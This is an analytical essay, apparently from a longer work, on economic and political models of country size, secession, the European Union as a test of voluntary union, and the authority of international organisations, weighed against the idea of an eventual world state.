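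A world state would survive such a vote only if g were no more than 4K. Its most distant citizens would bear a distance cost of g/2, so their dislike of the government would have to be worth no more than twice their taxes. A world state would be efficient for values of g up to 8K, so if g were between 4K and 8K, citizens would vote to break it up even though it was the best arrangement.

In theory the people in the middle could pay those at the edges to stay. Spolaore works out such payments for a union of three regions and finds that voters would then break up the union only when it was inefficient. But a region may not trust the government to keep paying once the region has given up its chance to leave. Italy partly solved this problem for its German-speaking province of Bolzano through a 1971 treaty with Austria, which promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes about it to the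 International Court of Justice.

The exact figure of 41 per cent depends on the model's assumptions. In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) lets voters choose public spending as well as borders. He still usually finds too many countries, but countries can be too large when private spending is a poor substitute for public spending, as with defence. The model also takes people's preferences as given, although governments spend a great deal on changing them through schools and national languages.

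For most of history, rulers rather than voters drew borders, and a ruler who can ignore distant subjects gains from having more of them to tax. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) concludes that democratisation leads to secessions. This fits the Soviet Union, whose republics left soon after their first competitive elections. It fits decolonisation less well, since many colonies became dictatorships within a few years of independence and did not break up.

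### Less war, more countries

War enters the model as a reason to be large. Suppose that p is the chance that dealings between people from different countries turn into conflict, and e is what each person has at stake. The number of countries that voters choose then becomes

N = √((g − pe)/2K)

People in a larger country deal with fewer foreigners and share the cost of defence with more taxpayers. If pe were half of g in the earlier example, voters would choose 100 countries instead of 141. If the danger then disappeared, the number would rise to 141.

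A safer world could have more conflicts because it would have more borders. Suppose the chance that a cross-border dealing ends in conflict falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and this leads two countries to split into ten. The share of dealings that cross a border rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so the share of all dealings that end in conflict rises from 25 to 36 per cent. Alesina and Spolaore offer this as an explanation of why local wars did not decline after the Cold War.

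This is Carneiro's process in reverse, and it gives an economic reason to expect, as Turchin and Gavrilets do, that a world state with no outside enemy would break up.

### Trade, empires and unions

Open trade also helps small countries, because they can sell to the whole world rather than only within their own borders. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg tested this in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* and found that how much a country benefits economically from being large depends on how open it is to trade. Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, had the world's highest income per person in 2000.

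The idea that trade favours small states explains the period after 1945 but not the one before 1914. According to Gancia and colleagues, trade rose from 2 per cent of world output in 1820 to 8 per cent a century later, fell to about 5 per cent between the wars, and had passed 20 per cent by 2010. If trade simply favoured small states, their number should have grown in the nineteenth century too.

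Gancia and colleagues reply that governments do two jobs, which need not belong to the same body. They provide services such as schools, about which people disagree, and they regulate markets, where people mostly want the same thing. When one government does both, more trade makes borders more costly, and the way to remove a border is to enlarge the country. Let F be the fixed cost of a government, D the cost of sharing services with people who want different ones, and bT the gains from trade that borders block. The best size for a country, as a share of the world, is then

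S = √(F/(D − bT))

As the possible gains from trade grow, so do countries, and more people receive services that don't suit them. Eventually it becomes worth paying for a second level of government, an international union that regulates markets for all its members. Countries no longer need to be large in order to trade, and their best size falls to

S = √(F/D)

For example, let D be 1 and F be 0.0001. With no gains from trade, the best number of countries is 100. When bT reaches 0.75, that number has fallen to 50. If the union costs each member 0.74, the union becomes worthwhile at this point, and the number of countries jumps back to 100.

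An extension of the model covers empires. In it, strong regions conquer weak ones to gain access to their markets, as long as conquest is cheaper than forming a union. When a union later becomes the cheaper way to trade, the empires give up their colonies. Gancia and colleagues report that, in data since 1870, growing trade was associated with territorial expansion before international unions existed and with contraction afterwards.

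The model fits the general trend, but it fits the timing less well. The Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires broke up after the First World War, when trade was shrinking and nothing like a world trade union existed. India and many African states put up high tariffs after independence, which is hard to explain if access to world markets made independence attractive. The simple version of the model also predicts that the number of countries will return to its starting level, but the world has at least 65 more states than in 1820. Trade better explains how Luxembourg and Singapore can prosper than why Ghana or Algeria became independent.

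### Nationalism and recognition

The colonies' own politics explain more of the timing. By 1945 many colonies had nationalist parties whose leaders had learned in colonial schools and armies that nations normally govern themselves. The war had bankrupted Britain and humiliated France and the Netherlands, which had lost Asian colonies to Japan. France then fought long wars to keep Indochina and Algeria and lost both. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the old empires, at least in principle.

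The United Nations made independence easier to keep. In 1960 its General Assembly declared that a lack of political or economic preparation should never be an excuse for delaying independence. A new state no longer had to show that it could defend itself or even govern its territory. It received a seat, a vote and a claim to its borders. Somalia kept its seat through most of the 1990s without a functioning central government.

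In earlier centuries, a neighbour would probably have absorbed a very weak state. If other governments keep such states in existence, war no longer removes poor institutions, and one of the best-supported causes of larger political units no longer operates.

### The norm against conquest

States used to disappear often. The world had 125 states in 1820 and only 54 in 1914, so at least 71 of the original 125 lost their independence in less than a century. Some joined Germany or Italy, and European empires took many of the others.

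Violent takeovers of whole states have been rare since 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is the clearest case that lasted. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. The states that have disappeared since, such as East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, mostly merged or dissolved without a foreign invasion.

In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the decline in conquest after 1945 to a norm against it, backed by American power. She finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to be conquered, because each rival fears that the other will take them first. An outside power that punishes conquest can remove that fear. But the norm's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the same period. Nuclear weapons made great-power wars more dangerous, and open trade let countries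 buy what they might once have seized.

Fazal also warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, then claimed four more regions that it did not fully control. Ukraine has survived as a state with the help of Western weapons and money. In January 2025, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. A year later he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. The norm against conquest has relied on American support, which is now less certain.

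### How often secession succeeds

The norm protects existing states from their neighbours, and existing states also protect one another from secession. Spolaore cites a dataset from 2000 that lists secessionist movements in at least 52 countries. Since then, three regions have left a state and joined the UN: East Timor in 2002, Montenegro in 2006 and South Sudan in 2011. The success rate is clearly low, although these figures don't give it exactly, because a country can have several movements and some would settle for autonomy. The 2013 slides count separatist movements in 28 African countries, but only Eritrea and South Sudan have won full recognition by seceding from an independent African state.

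In all three cases since 2000, the government losing territory had agreed, however reluctantly, to a referendum. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 without Serbia's consent. More than a hundred countries recognise it, but Russia's veto keeps it out of the UN. Catalonia's leaders declared independence in 2017 after a referendum that Spain's courts had prohibited. Spain imposed direct rule, and no country recognised the new republic.

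In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* (E-International Relations, 2015), Alesina and Spolaore argue that governments have a vested interest in existing borders. They also think that more autonomy can persuade a region to stay, as it helped to do in Scotland's 2014 referendum. But in a model that Spolaore describes, giving regions more power reduces their wish to secede only in countries that are already highly decentralised, and can strengthen that wish elsewhere.

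The slides also list nine territories that might become states, including Palestine, Somaliland, Abkhazia and Nagorno-Karabakh. None has become a full UN member. Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, and almost all of the region's Armenian population fled. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised Palestine in September 2025, bringing the total to more than 150 countries, but the United States can veto its UN membership. In December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland, which had governed itself since 1991.

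The most likely new state is Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea. Almost 98 per cent of its voters chose independence in 2019, and its leaders are aiming for September 2027. But the vote was not binding, and Papua New Guinea's parliament has the final say. Even if Bougainville succeeds, the number of states has almost stopped rising. It rose by about two a year between 1946 and 2002, but the UN has admitted no new members since 2011.

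### Whether size still matters

The rise in the number of states after 1945 only brought the effective number of polities back towards Taagepera's long-run trend in land area. The rise is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the trend will continue by itself. States grew because they needed size for defence and trade, and since 1945 small states have been able to get both without merging.

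Small countries can stay independent only while markets are open, they have allies and other governments refuse to accept conquest. Etro's model has two stable outcomes, one with small, open countries and one with large, protectionist countries, and everyone is better off in the first. A world could move from one to the other. The United States raised its tariffs in 2025 to their highest level in decades, and if other large economies did the same, small states would lose some of the trade that makes independence viable. More wars of conquest would also make independence harder to sustain.

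Such a change would favour larger states or closer alliances, but not necessarily a single state, because a world state would remove the danger that had encouraged countries to merge.

In Gancia and colleagues' model, the world moves toward unity in a different way, with more countries but eventually only one market regulator. The best union covers the whole world because each new member makes membership more valuable to the others. The regulator would not be a singleton, since it would control neither taxes nor armies. The result also assumes that people everywhere want much the same market rules. They disagree far more about who should command an army, so the same reasoning may not apply to military union.

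## The European Union as a test of voluntary union

The European Union (EU), with 27 members, is the closest thing so far to the market union in Gancia and colleagues' model. It is also the best available test of Carneiro's view that larger polities come only from force, or, as he said in his 2005 interview, that "societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty", because its members joined by treaty rather than conquest.

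In his 1970 article, Carneiro had made an exception for outside pressure. A single group of states that freely gave up their independence would refute the 2005 version. To refute the 1970 version, the states would also have to be free of serious outside pressure, but a defender can nearly always find some because most states have had a threatening neighbour at some point. Under either version the surrender has to be final, so handing over a power that the state can take back does not count.

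### What the members have given up

EU members share power by pooling it (deciding jointly under rules that let the other members outvote one of them) and by delegating it (handing decisions to an independent body). The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) lists five fields in which only the Union may make law: the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for countries that use the euro, the conservation of fish stocks, and trade policy.

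| Field | Who decides | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and trade policy | EU only | Usually not |
| Competition rules | EU only | No |
| Interest rates in the euro area | European Central Bank | No |
| Most market and environmental law | Majority of governments, with the European Parliament | No |
| Foreign policy, EU finances, new members, harmonising indirect taxes | All governments together | Yes |
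| Armed forces, income tax, pensions | Each member | Does not arise |

National ministers vote on EU laws in the Council. According to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*, they decide about 80 per cent of its legislative work by qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the members (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* adds that at least four members must object to block a law. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, but they cannot block a law that all 24 other members vote for.

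The supremacy of EU law began with a dispute over an unpaid electricity bill. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) describes how a Milan lawyer, Flaminio Costa, refused to pay Italy's newly nationalised electricity company. Italy's Constitutional Court held that a later Italian law overrode the earlier European treaty. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that any European rule people can rely on directly in court overrides even later national laws, because otherwise a member could escape the treaty by passing a new law. The judgment, *Flaminio Costa v ENEL* (1964), refers to a "permanent limitation" of the members' sovereign rights.

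National courts have never fully accepted that EU law takes precedence over national law. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* notes that the principle appears only in a declaration attached to the treaties, not in the treaties themselves. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the European Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a case about bond purchases. The dispute ended without a break, but it did not settle which court has final authority.

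Majority voting also took decades to have much effect. After France boycotted the Council in 1965, the members agreed in the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966 to keep looking for agreement when a country's vital interests were at stake. CVCE, a European history archive, reports that unanimity was standard practice from then until 1985, even where the treaty did not require it.

### What they have kept

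The Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State" (European Union, 2020). A common defence would need a unanimous decision by national leaders, and NATO, the American-led alliance, remains the foundation of collective defence for the member states that belong to it. The Union has only the powers that its members have given it, and every member must ratify any treaty change that gives it more.

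Any member may also leave. The treaties stop applying to it two years after it gives notice, even without a withdrawal agreement. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) notes that several constitutional courts considered a unilateral right to withdraw necessary to preserve national sovereignty. If sovereignty means supreme authority, the right to leave matters more than all the transferred powers together.

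The EU has very little money of its own. In November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council (where the heads of government meet), proposed spending €1.582 trillion over the seven years from 2028, according to AiSeek's *EU leaders leave €1.582 trillion budget unresolved after 12-hour summit* (2026). That is about €226 billion a year, or a little over 1 per cent of the members' combined output. The US federal government spends about 23 per cent of American output, and the Swiss federal government, one of the weakest federal governments, about 10 per cent of Swiss output.

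Matthijs and Parsons (2023) point out that, oddly, the EU has few resources of its own but supervises its members' budgets more closely than most federal governments would dare to. This supervision does not give it control over those budgets, however, and no government has ever paid a fine for running too large a deficit.

Enforcement is generally weak because the EU cannot compel a government by force. In 2015 it adopted a legally binding scheme to share out 160,000 refugees, and several members refused to carry it out. Compliance has been better where a government had more to lose. In October 2018 the European Court suspended a Polish law that forced senior judges into early retirement, and Poland reinstated them the next month. When Poland later refused to pay fines in another dispute over its courts, the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted them from Poland's EU funds. Such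 deductions work only on a member that receives EU money and wants to stay in the EU.

### Four explanations

In 1958, the political scientist Ernst Haas expected that integration in one field would create pressure to integrate others. Hooghe and Marks (2019) explain how this "spillover" works in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*. Governments integrate one policy without foreseeing the consequences, problems appear in a related policy, and by then the first step is too hard to reverse. For example, when a group of members abolished passport checks between them, they needed common rules on which country should handle an asylum claim. Business groups and EU officials press for the next step because they gain from it. The theory predicts that integration will increase over time despite setbacks, and that crises will usually lead to more of it.

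Andrew Moravcsik's theory gives momentum a much smaller role. Firms and other domestic groups tell their governments what they want, and the governments bargain with each other, then give EU institutions just enough power to make sure everyone keeps the deal. The countries that need an agreement least can hold out longest, so they get the best terms. If he is right, integration should go only as far as the economic gains justify.

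Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks accept that trade creates pressure for common government, but they think national identity can outweigh that pressure. The outcome depends largely on who decides. Officials and lobbyists can settle a technical question quietly, whereas elections and referendums let parties appeal to voters who feel exclusively French or Hungarian. Unlike the other two theories, theirs readily allows for disintegration. Moravcsik replies that such public quarrels have little effect on policy. In *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us about the debate* (2019), Hooghe and Marks answer that radical nationalism has had a marked effect on the EU.

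William Riker argued that federations begin with a bargain in which politicians give up independence to meet a military or diplomatic threat, or to prepare for aggression of their own. According to Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of student notes on his 1975 chapter, he predicted that the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared, and he said the same of a world federation. McNamara and Kelemen (2021) make a similar argument in *State-building and the European Union*. They observe that power has been centralised most completely where market and security pressures were both present, and they argue that the EU is strong in law but weak in money and force because it faced mainly market pressure.

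### From a European army to common debt

Europe came close to a common army in the 1950s. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm, and France proposed placing German soldiers in a European force. Six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. In August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the treaty by 319 votes to 264, and West Germany joined NATO the following year.

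Riker held only that a threat is necessary, so this failure doesn't refute him, but it does show how little a threat explains by itself. The Soviet threat had eased after Stalin died and the fighting in Korea stopped, but Soviet troops were still in East Germany. The more important difference from Riker's federations was that NATO offered protection without a merger. National feeling mattered too, and many deputies would not merge much of the French army into a joint force with Germans ten years after the German occupation. The six turned to trade instead and agreed on a common market in 1957.

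Haas's theory fits the euro best. The single market of the 1980s led to a common currency, which the members agreed on in 1992, after the Soviet Union had disappeared. Countries that adopted it could no longer devalue or set their own interest rates, and the EU had no common fund to help one that got into trouble. When Greece came close to bankruptcy in 2010, its partners therefore had to choose between rescuing it and risking the currency. They created a permanent rescue fund and later put their largest banks under the supervision of the European Central Bank. As Hooghe and Marks observe, they integrated in ways they had previously rejected.

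Moravcsik's theory better explains the terms of the bailouts. Northern countries, above all Germany, could wait longer than Greece, and the bailouts came as loans with strict conditions. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' conditions in a referendum, and about a week later their government accepted terms at least as harsh. So a vote against integration doesn't always succeed. It is also hard to call Greece's consent entirely voluntary, although the pressure was financial and came from inside the union. Hooghe and Marks's theory explains why governments avoided a common treasury, which their voters would have seen as paying for foreigners.

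During the pandemic in 2020, governments went further than they had in the euro crisis, agreeing to borrow €750 billion together (in 2018 prices) and distribute more than half of it as grants. Germany, which had long opposed common debt, helped to propose the plan. The pandemic threatened every member and nobody could blame it on Greek or Italian overspending, so the identity argument was weaker than before. The threat was not military, which counts against the idea that only a military danger can move money to the centre. But the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden obtained larger rebates on their budget contributions in return for their consent, much as Moravcsik would expect, and governments described the borrowing as a one-off.

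The budget dispute now includes repayment of the pandemic debt, for which Costa's 2026 proposal set aside €140 billion. Haas would expect the repayments to push governments towards a genuine EU tax, but every member state would have to agree to one.

### Britain's exit

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the EU by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent (Tobler and Beglinger 2017, *The Development of European Integration*). Haas's theory gives strong reasons to expect them to stay. Britain had been a member for 43 years, sent 43.4 per cent of its exports to the rest of the EU and bought 53.3 per cent of its imports there. Hooghe and Marks attribute the result to national identity and immigration, and think the Remain campaign's economic warnings never addressed the Leave campaign's case.

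The aftermath is harder to reconcile with Moravcsik's earlier claim that Brexit was "illusory". By his reasoning, Britain would leave in name but stay in the single market. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and the single market and customs union at the end of that year. He was more accurate about bargaining power. Britain needed a trade deal more than the EU did, and it accepted checks on goods moving from its own mainland to Northern Ireland.

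No other member has followed Britain out. In France, Marine Le Pen's party dropped its plan to abandon the euro, which suggests that the costs Haas's followers emphasise deter voters once they can see them. Even so, Britain was one of the largest members, and it left after a referendum and a formal letter of notice, without anyone considering using force to stop it. The "permanent limitation" of sovereign rights declared in 1964 lasted only as long as membership, which is good evidence that the members kept their sovereignty.

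### Defence and enlargement since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 posed the kind of threat that Riker thought necessary. If the lack of such a threat had kept Europe from creating a common army, governments should then have started building one.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, EU members mostly strengthened their own armies rather than creating a common defence. In 2025 the EU agreed to lend members up to €150 billion for weapons, but the weapons belong to national forces. Finland and Sweden had been in the EU since 1995, but they joined NATO when they felt threatened. Almost five years after the invasion, national leaders had not used the treaty clause that would create a common defence.

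The EU's common spending has grown more than its common command. In December 2025 leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, but only after exempting Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the costs. Costa said his budget proposal would raise EU defence spending by 232 per cent, though from a low base. The Fondation Robert Schuman's *Cadre financier pluriannuel 2028-2034* reports that moving money from farms and poorer regions to defence upset the usual balance between members, and that France might demand a rebate. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported in late November that leaders had failed to agree and were due to try again on 17 and 18 December.

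Enlargement has moved slowly too. Ukraine applied within days of the invasion, became a candidate in June 2022 and opened negotiations two years later. As of late 2026, no country had joined since Croatia in 2013. Every existing member must consent to each new one, and Hungary used this requirement to hold up Ukraine's application. Costa's proposal also cut planned spending on external action by 21 per cent, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026), which listed enlargement among the areas that lost most.

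It may be too early to judge, since states often take decades to build. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2022) instead objects that McNamara and Kelemen's explanation neglects the period in which the EU was founded. Medieval kings centralised power at the expense of lords and towns. A European government would have to take power from states that already have professional armies, tax offices and voters who identify with them, and a threat may lead people to rely on those states instead.

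### Philadelphia and the West Indies

The American union of 1787 is the usual example of a voluntary union that became a state. Under the thirteen states' first constitution, Congress could not tax and had to ask the states for money. Britain still held forts on American soil, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, and indebted farmers had just rebelled in Massachusetts. These conditions are close to those of Riker's bargain. The delegates in Philadelphia gave the new government the power to tax and raise an army. They also let the constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, whereas one EU member can stop a new treaty.

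But the states did not clearly agree to stay for good. *The Philadelphian system* (2009) treats the union from 1787 to 1861 as an intermediate structure between the anarchy of separate states and the hierarchy of a single one. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government brought them back in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. At least half of this case arguably supports Carneiro, because the states formed the union by consent but were kept in it by force.

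The West Indies Federation, which ten British Caribbean territories formed in 1958, looked more like the EU. Its government could not levy an income tax in its first five years and depended on contributions from the islands. It faced no serious enemy, and Britain still handled its defence. Jamaicans voted to leave in 1961, Trinidad followed, and the federation dissolved in 1962. Riker thought founding it had been a wasted effort. The EU survived Britain's departure partly because Britain had only about 13 per cent of the EU's population, whereas Jamaica had about half of the federation's.

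### Whether the world could follow

The EU refutes the idea that states transfer important powers only when they are conquered. Its members let others outvote them on much of their economic law, and after the Soviet threat had gone, most of them gave up their currencies. The notes on Riker conclude that this proves him "flat wrong". That goes too far, because the members have not handed over the armies and taxes that Riker's federations were meant to provide. Carneiro's claim also survives if sovereignty means final authority, though mainly because the EU's members have never tested it.

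For markets, then, Europe offers a plausible route to wider union without a common enemy. The same route would be harder for the whole world. EU countries are all democracies, at least in principle, and even the poorest have around two thirds of the EU average income per person after adjusting for prices. Some African countries have less than a tenth of the world average. Common rules and shared debts would therefore mean much larger transfers worldwide, between people who have less reason to trust one another.

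Europe has not yet shown how states could voluntarily combine their armed forces, and its record is hard to interpret because the United States has protected most of it since 1949. American protection reduced the need for a European army and made a rearmed Germany less frightening to its neighbours. If that protection ended, Europeans might form the federation that Riker's theory allows for, or they might go back to competing with one another. Neither outcome would help a world union much, because such a union would have no outside protector to reassure its members while they disarmed and, like the last polity in Turchin and Gavrilets's argument, no outside enemy to hold it together.

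## International organisations and treaties without a world state

Outside Europe, governments have mostly cooperated without forming unions. Since the early nineteenth century they have founded hundreds of international organisations and signed tens of thousands of treaties. Bostrom treats this as a continuation of the trend from bands to states, which is plausible only if some of these organisations can make a state act against its wishes.

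### Counts of organisations and treaties

The Union of International Associations (UIA), a research institute in Brussels, publishes a yearbook with counts of international organisations going back to 1909. The figures below come from its *Historical overview of number of international organizations by type 1909-2010* and, for 2022, its *Number of international organizations by type*. They cover conventional intergovernmental organisations, a category that excludes offshoots of other bodies.

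| Year | All conventional organisations | Open to all countries | Regional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 37 | | |
| 1951 | 123 | | |
| 1985 | 378 | 30 | 296 |
| 2010 | 241 | 35 | 170 |
| 2022 | 291 | 37 | 213 |

The number tripled between 1951 and 1985, partly because newly independent countries set up regional bodies, and then fell by more than a third by 2010. Changes in classification may explain some of the fall. Organisations open to all countries, which matter most for the singleton hypothesis, increased slowly throughout. UIA gives a much larger total of 7,868 intergovernmental bodies of all types, but over two thirds of these are treaties or inactive.

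Treaties are harder to count. United Nations' *Treaty Series 3191* puts the UN's collection at about 30,000. That figure must be out of date, because the treaty banning nuclear weapons, registered in January 2021, is number 56,487. Most treaties bind only two governments. Access to Law's *United Nations Treaty Collection* mentions just over 560 major multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. UNCTAD's *International investment agreements database update* (2026) counts 3,369 investment agreements, at least 44 of them signed in 2025.

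### Dead and dormant organisations

*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) reports that 200 of the 534 international organisations founded since 1815 have ended. The figures come from the other standard dataset, Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, which includes any intergovernmental organisation with at least three member states.

Others survive but do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, checked whether international economic organisations still met and made progress on their stated aims. About 52 per cent did. Another 38 per cent were "zombies", which stayed open but achieved little, and 10 per cent were effectively dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as chair, and did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray finds that organisations are more likely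 to stay active if their secretariats can attract good staff and act independently.

Cooperation can continue after an international organisation closes. Dijkstra and colleagues traced 26 major organisations that had closed and found that other bodies had taken over all the work of nine and part of the work of twelve. The other five disappeared entirely. The League of Nations passed its remaining assets to the United Nations, which still uses the League's palace in Geneva. Governments evidently want many of these services to continue but feel free to replace the organisations that provide them.

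### Scoring authority

A count of international organisations gives a postal union the same weight as a war-making council, so researchers have tried to measure authority separately. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 organisations on pooling and delegation for every year from 1950 to 2010, and *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) extends the scores to 2019. The scores cover six kinds of decision: making policy, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members who don't pay, admitting members and suspending them (Hooghe, 2017).

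The delegation score rises with the role that independent bodies, such as a secretariat or court, play in these decisions. The pooling score rises as members lose their vetoes, but a majority vote counts for less if the result is not binding or if each state must ratify it. A simplified version shows the idea. For each kind of decision, let v be 0 if every member has a veto, 0.5 if a two-thirds majority can decide and 1 if a bare majority can. Let b be 1 if the decision binds everyone without further ratification, and 0 otherwise. Then

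P = (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + v₆b₆) / 6

An organisation scores 1/6, or 0.17, if it sets its budget and admits members by two-thirds votes and decides everything else unanimously. The score would not change if a bare majority could pass non-binding policy recommendations.

Delegation and pooling scores need not rise together. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that governments delegate to reduce the time and effort that cooperation takes, which grow with the number of members and subjects. When governments pool authority, they give up their power to veto decisions.

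A paper from GIGA, a German research institute, reports that the formal authority of international organisations has grown significantly, especially since the end of the Cold War. But much of this authority may exist only on paper. The GIGA paper scores authority largely from written rules. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) does the same for more than 200 bodies within 34 organisations. Under either measure, a court with no judges left could keep a high score while its statute remained in force.

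Debre and Dijkstra (2023), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, found little decline since 1945 in the number of international organisations or in their authority, membership and output. But they also found that speakers in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned these organisations most often in 1996 and have mentioned them less since.

According to The Loop's *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, regional organisations that took on more policy areas divided their powers among more of their own organs rather than concentrating them in one. This is only weak evidence against a future singleton, since federal states also divide their powers.

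### Bodies that can overrule a state

The UN Security Council has the broadest powers of any international organisation. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. In September 2001, for example, the Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. Most states are therefore formally subject to a higher authority, but the five permanent members can veto any order they oppose.

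The Security Council's permanent members once agreed to limit their own vetoes. When the Council agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran, it let any party to the nuclear agreement with Iran start a process that would restore them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but it could not veto the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China, which had voted for the procedure in 2015, refused to recognise the result, and nobody could make them enforce the sanctions.

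The World Trade Organization (WTO) used to come closer to binding a great power. Its rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. In 2003 the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs, and the European Union prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. The EU's leverage came from its market, but the ruling made the retaliation lawful through a process the United States could not veto.

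The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now leave the ruling unresolved by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the United States has not joined them. The US Supreme Court, not the WTO, struck down many of the 2025 American tariffs in February 2026.

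Many investment treaties also allow a foreign company to take a government to binding arbitration, and a company that wins can ask courts in other countries to seize the government's commercial property. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. Russia lost its last challenge in the Dutch courts in 2025 but has not paid.

The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, including heads of government, but it has no police and depends on governments to arrest them. Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite the Court's warrant for his arrest. Hungary did the same for Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025 and announced that it would leave the Court. The United States, which never joined, has imposed sanctions on some of the Court's judges. The Philippines left the Court in 2019, but in March 2025 its government,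 by then controlled by political rivals of former president Rodrigo Duterte, arrested him and handed him over to the Court.

### Graber's case for voluntary federation

The average nation grew modestly in the twentieth century. Graber thinks political evolution may also have continued in a new form, because countries that feared another world war gave up some autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. A less favourable reading is that war and population pressure are not enough by themselves, and that any further growth will again come by force.

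To test this, Graber ran a regression with one observation per decade and found a strong relationship between population density and voluntary federation (N = 11, R² = 0.75, t = −5.19, p < 0.001). The t-value is presumably negative because his measure falls as countries federate, as a count of separate units would.

The result is much weaker than it looks, because almost any two quantities that move steadily in one direction for a century will be closely correlated. For example, we can score 1900 and 1910 as 0 because there was no world organisation, 1920 to 1940 as 1 for the League, and 1950 to 2000 as 2 for the United Nations. Regressing these scores on the calendar year alone gives R² = 0.80, which is higher than Graber's figure.

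The p-value calculation also assumes that the decades are independent, although a country that belonged to the UN in 1960 nearly always still belonged in 1970. The history contains two main events, the founding of the League and the founding of the UN, and each followed a world war. A better test would be whether federation advanced faster in the decades when density rose faster, but eleven observations are too few to show much.

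It is also doubtful that joining the UN should count as giving up autonomy, since membership helped most former colonies to keep theirs.

### Governance without government

In the 1990s the political scientists James Rosenau and Ernst-Otto Czempiel popularised the phrase "governance without government" for arrangements in which shared rules serve many of a government's functions without anyone in charge. Central bankers meeting in Basel, for instance, agree on how much capital banks should hold. No treaty obliges their countries to comply, but most countries write the standards into national law because a bank that ignores them may find it harder to do business abroad. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) argue that such informal rule-making is increasingly replacing formal international law, which they think is stagnating in quantity and quality.

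The member governments of major treaties meet in regular conferences, which *Collective decision making in international governance* describes as "international legislatures". Some of these conferences can decide by majority. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them.

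Sceptics reply that compliance may be high only because the rules require little. Gray cites several studies arguing that states join organisations whose rules match what they would have done anyway. A country with no plans to build chemical weapons can sign and obey a ban on them, but its compliance is not evidence that the ban is effective.

Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* gives this argument some support. It describes research that pooled estimates of treaties' effects and found that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties generally did better. Countries that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, so comparing the two groups can overstate or understate the treaty's effect.

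In the steel case, the United States withdrew tariffs it had already imposed and defended in court, which shows that states sometimes change course when they would rather not. It gave way because its trading partners could hurt it. Such pressure is much harder to apply when a treaty concerns torture or secret weapons. Networks of rules can therefore govern well where everyone gains from a common standard, or where other countries can shut out one that breaks the rules.

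### Withdrawals and debts in 2025 and 2026

The American withdrawals have tested how much international organisations depend on their strongest member. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, and Argentina left in March. The United States also left the Paris climate agreement in January and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of December. In early January President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. Many of the UN bodies have no separate membership, so withdrawing from them meant ending participation or funding.

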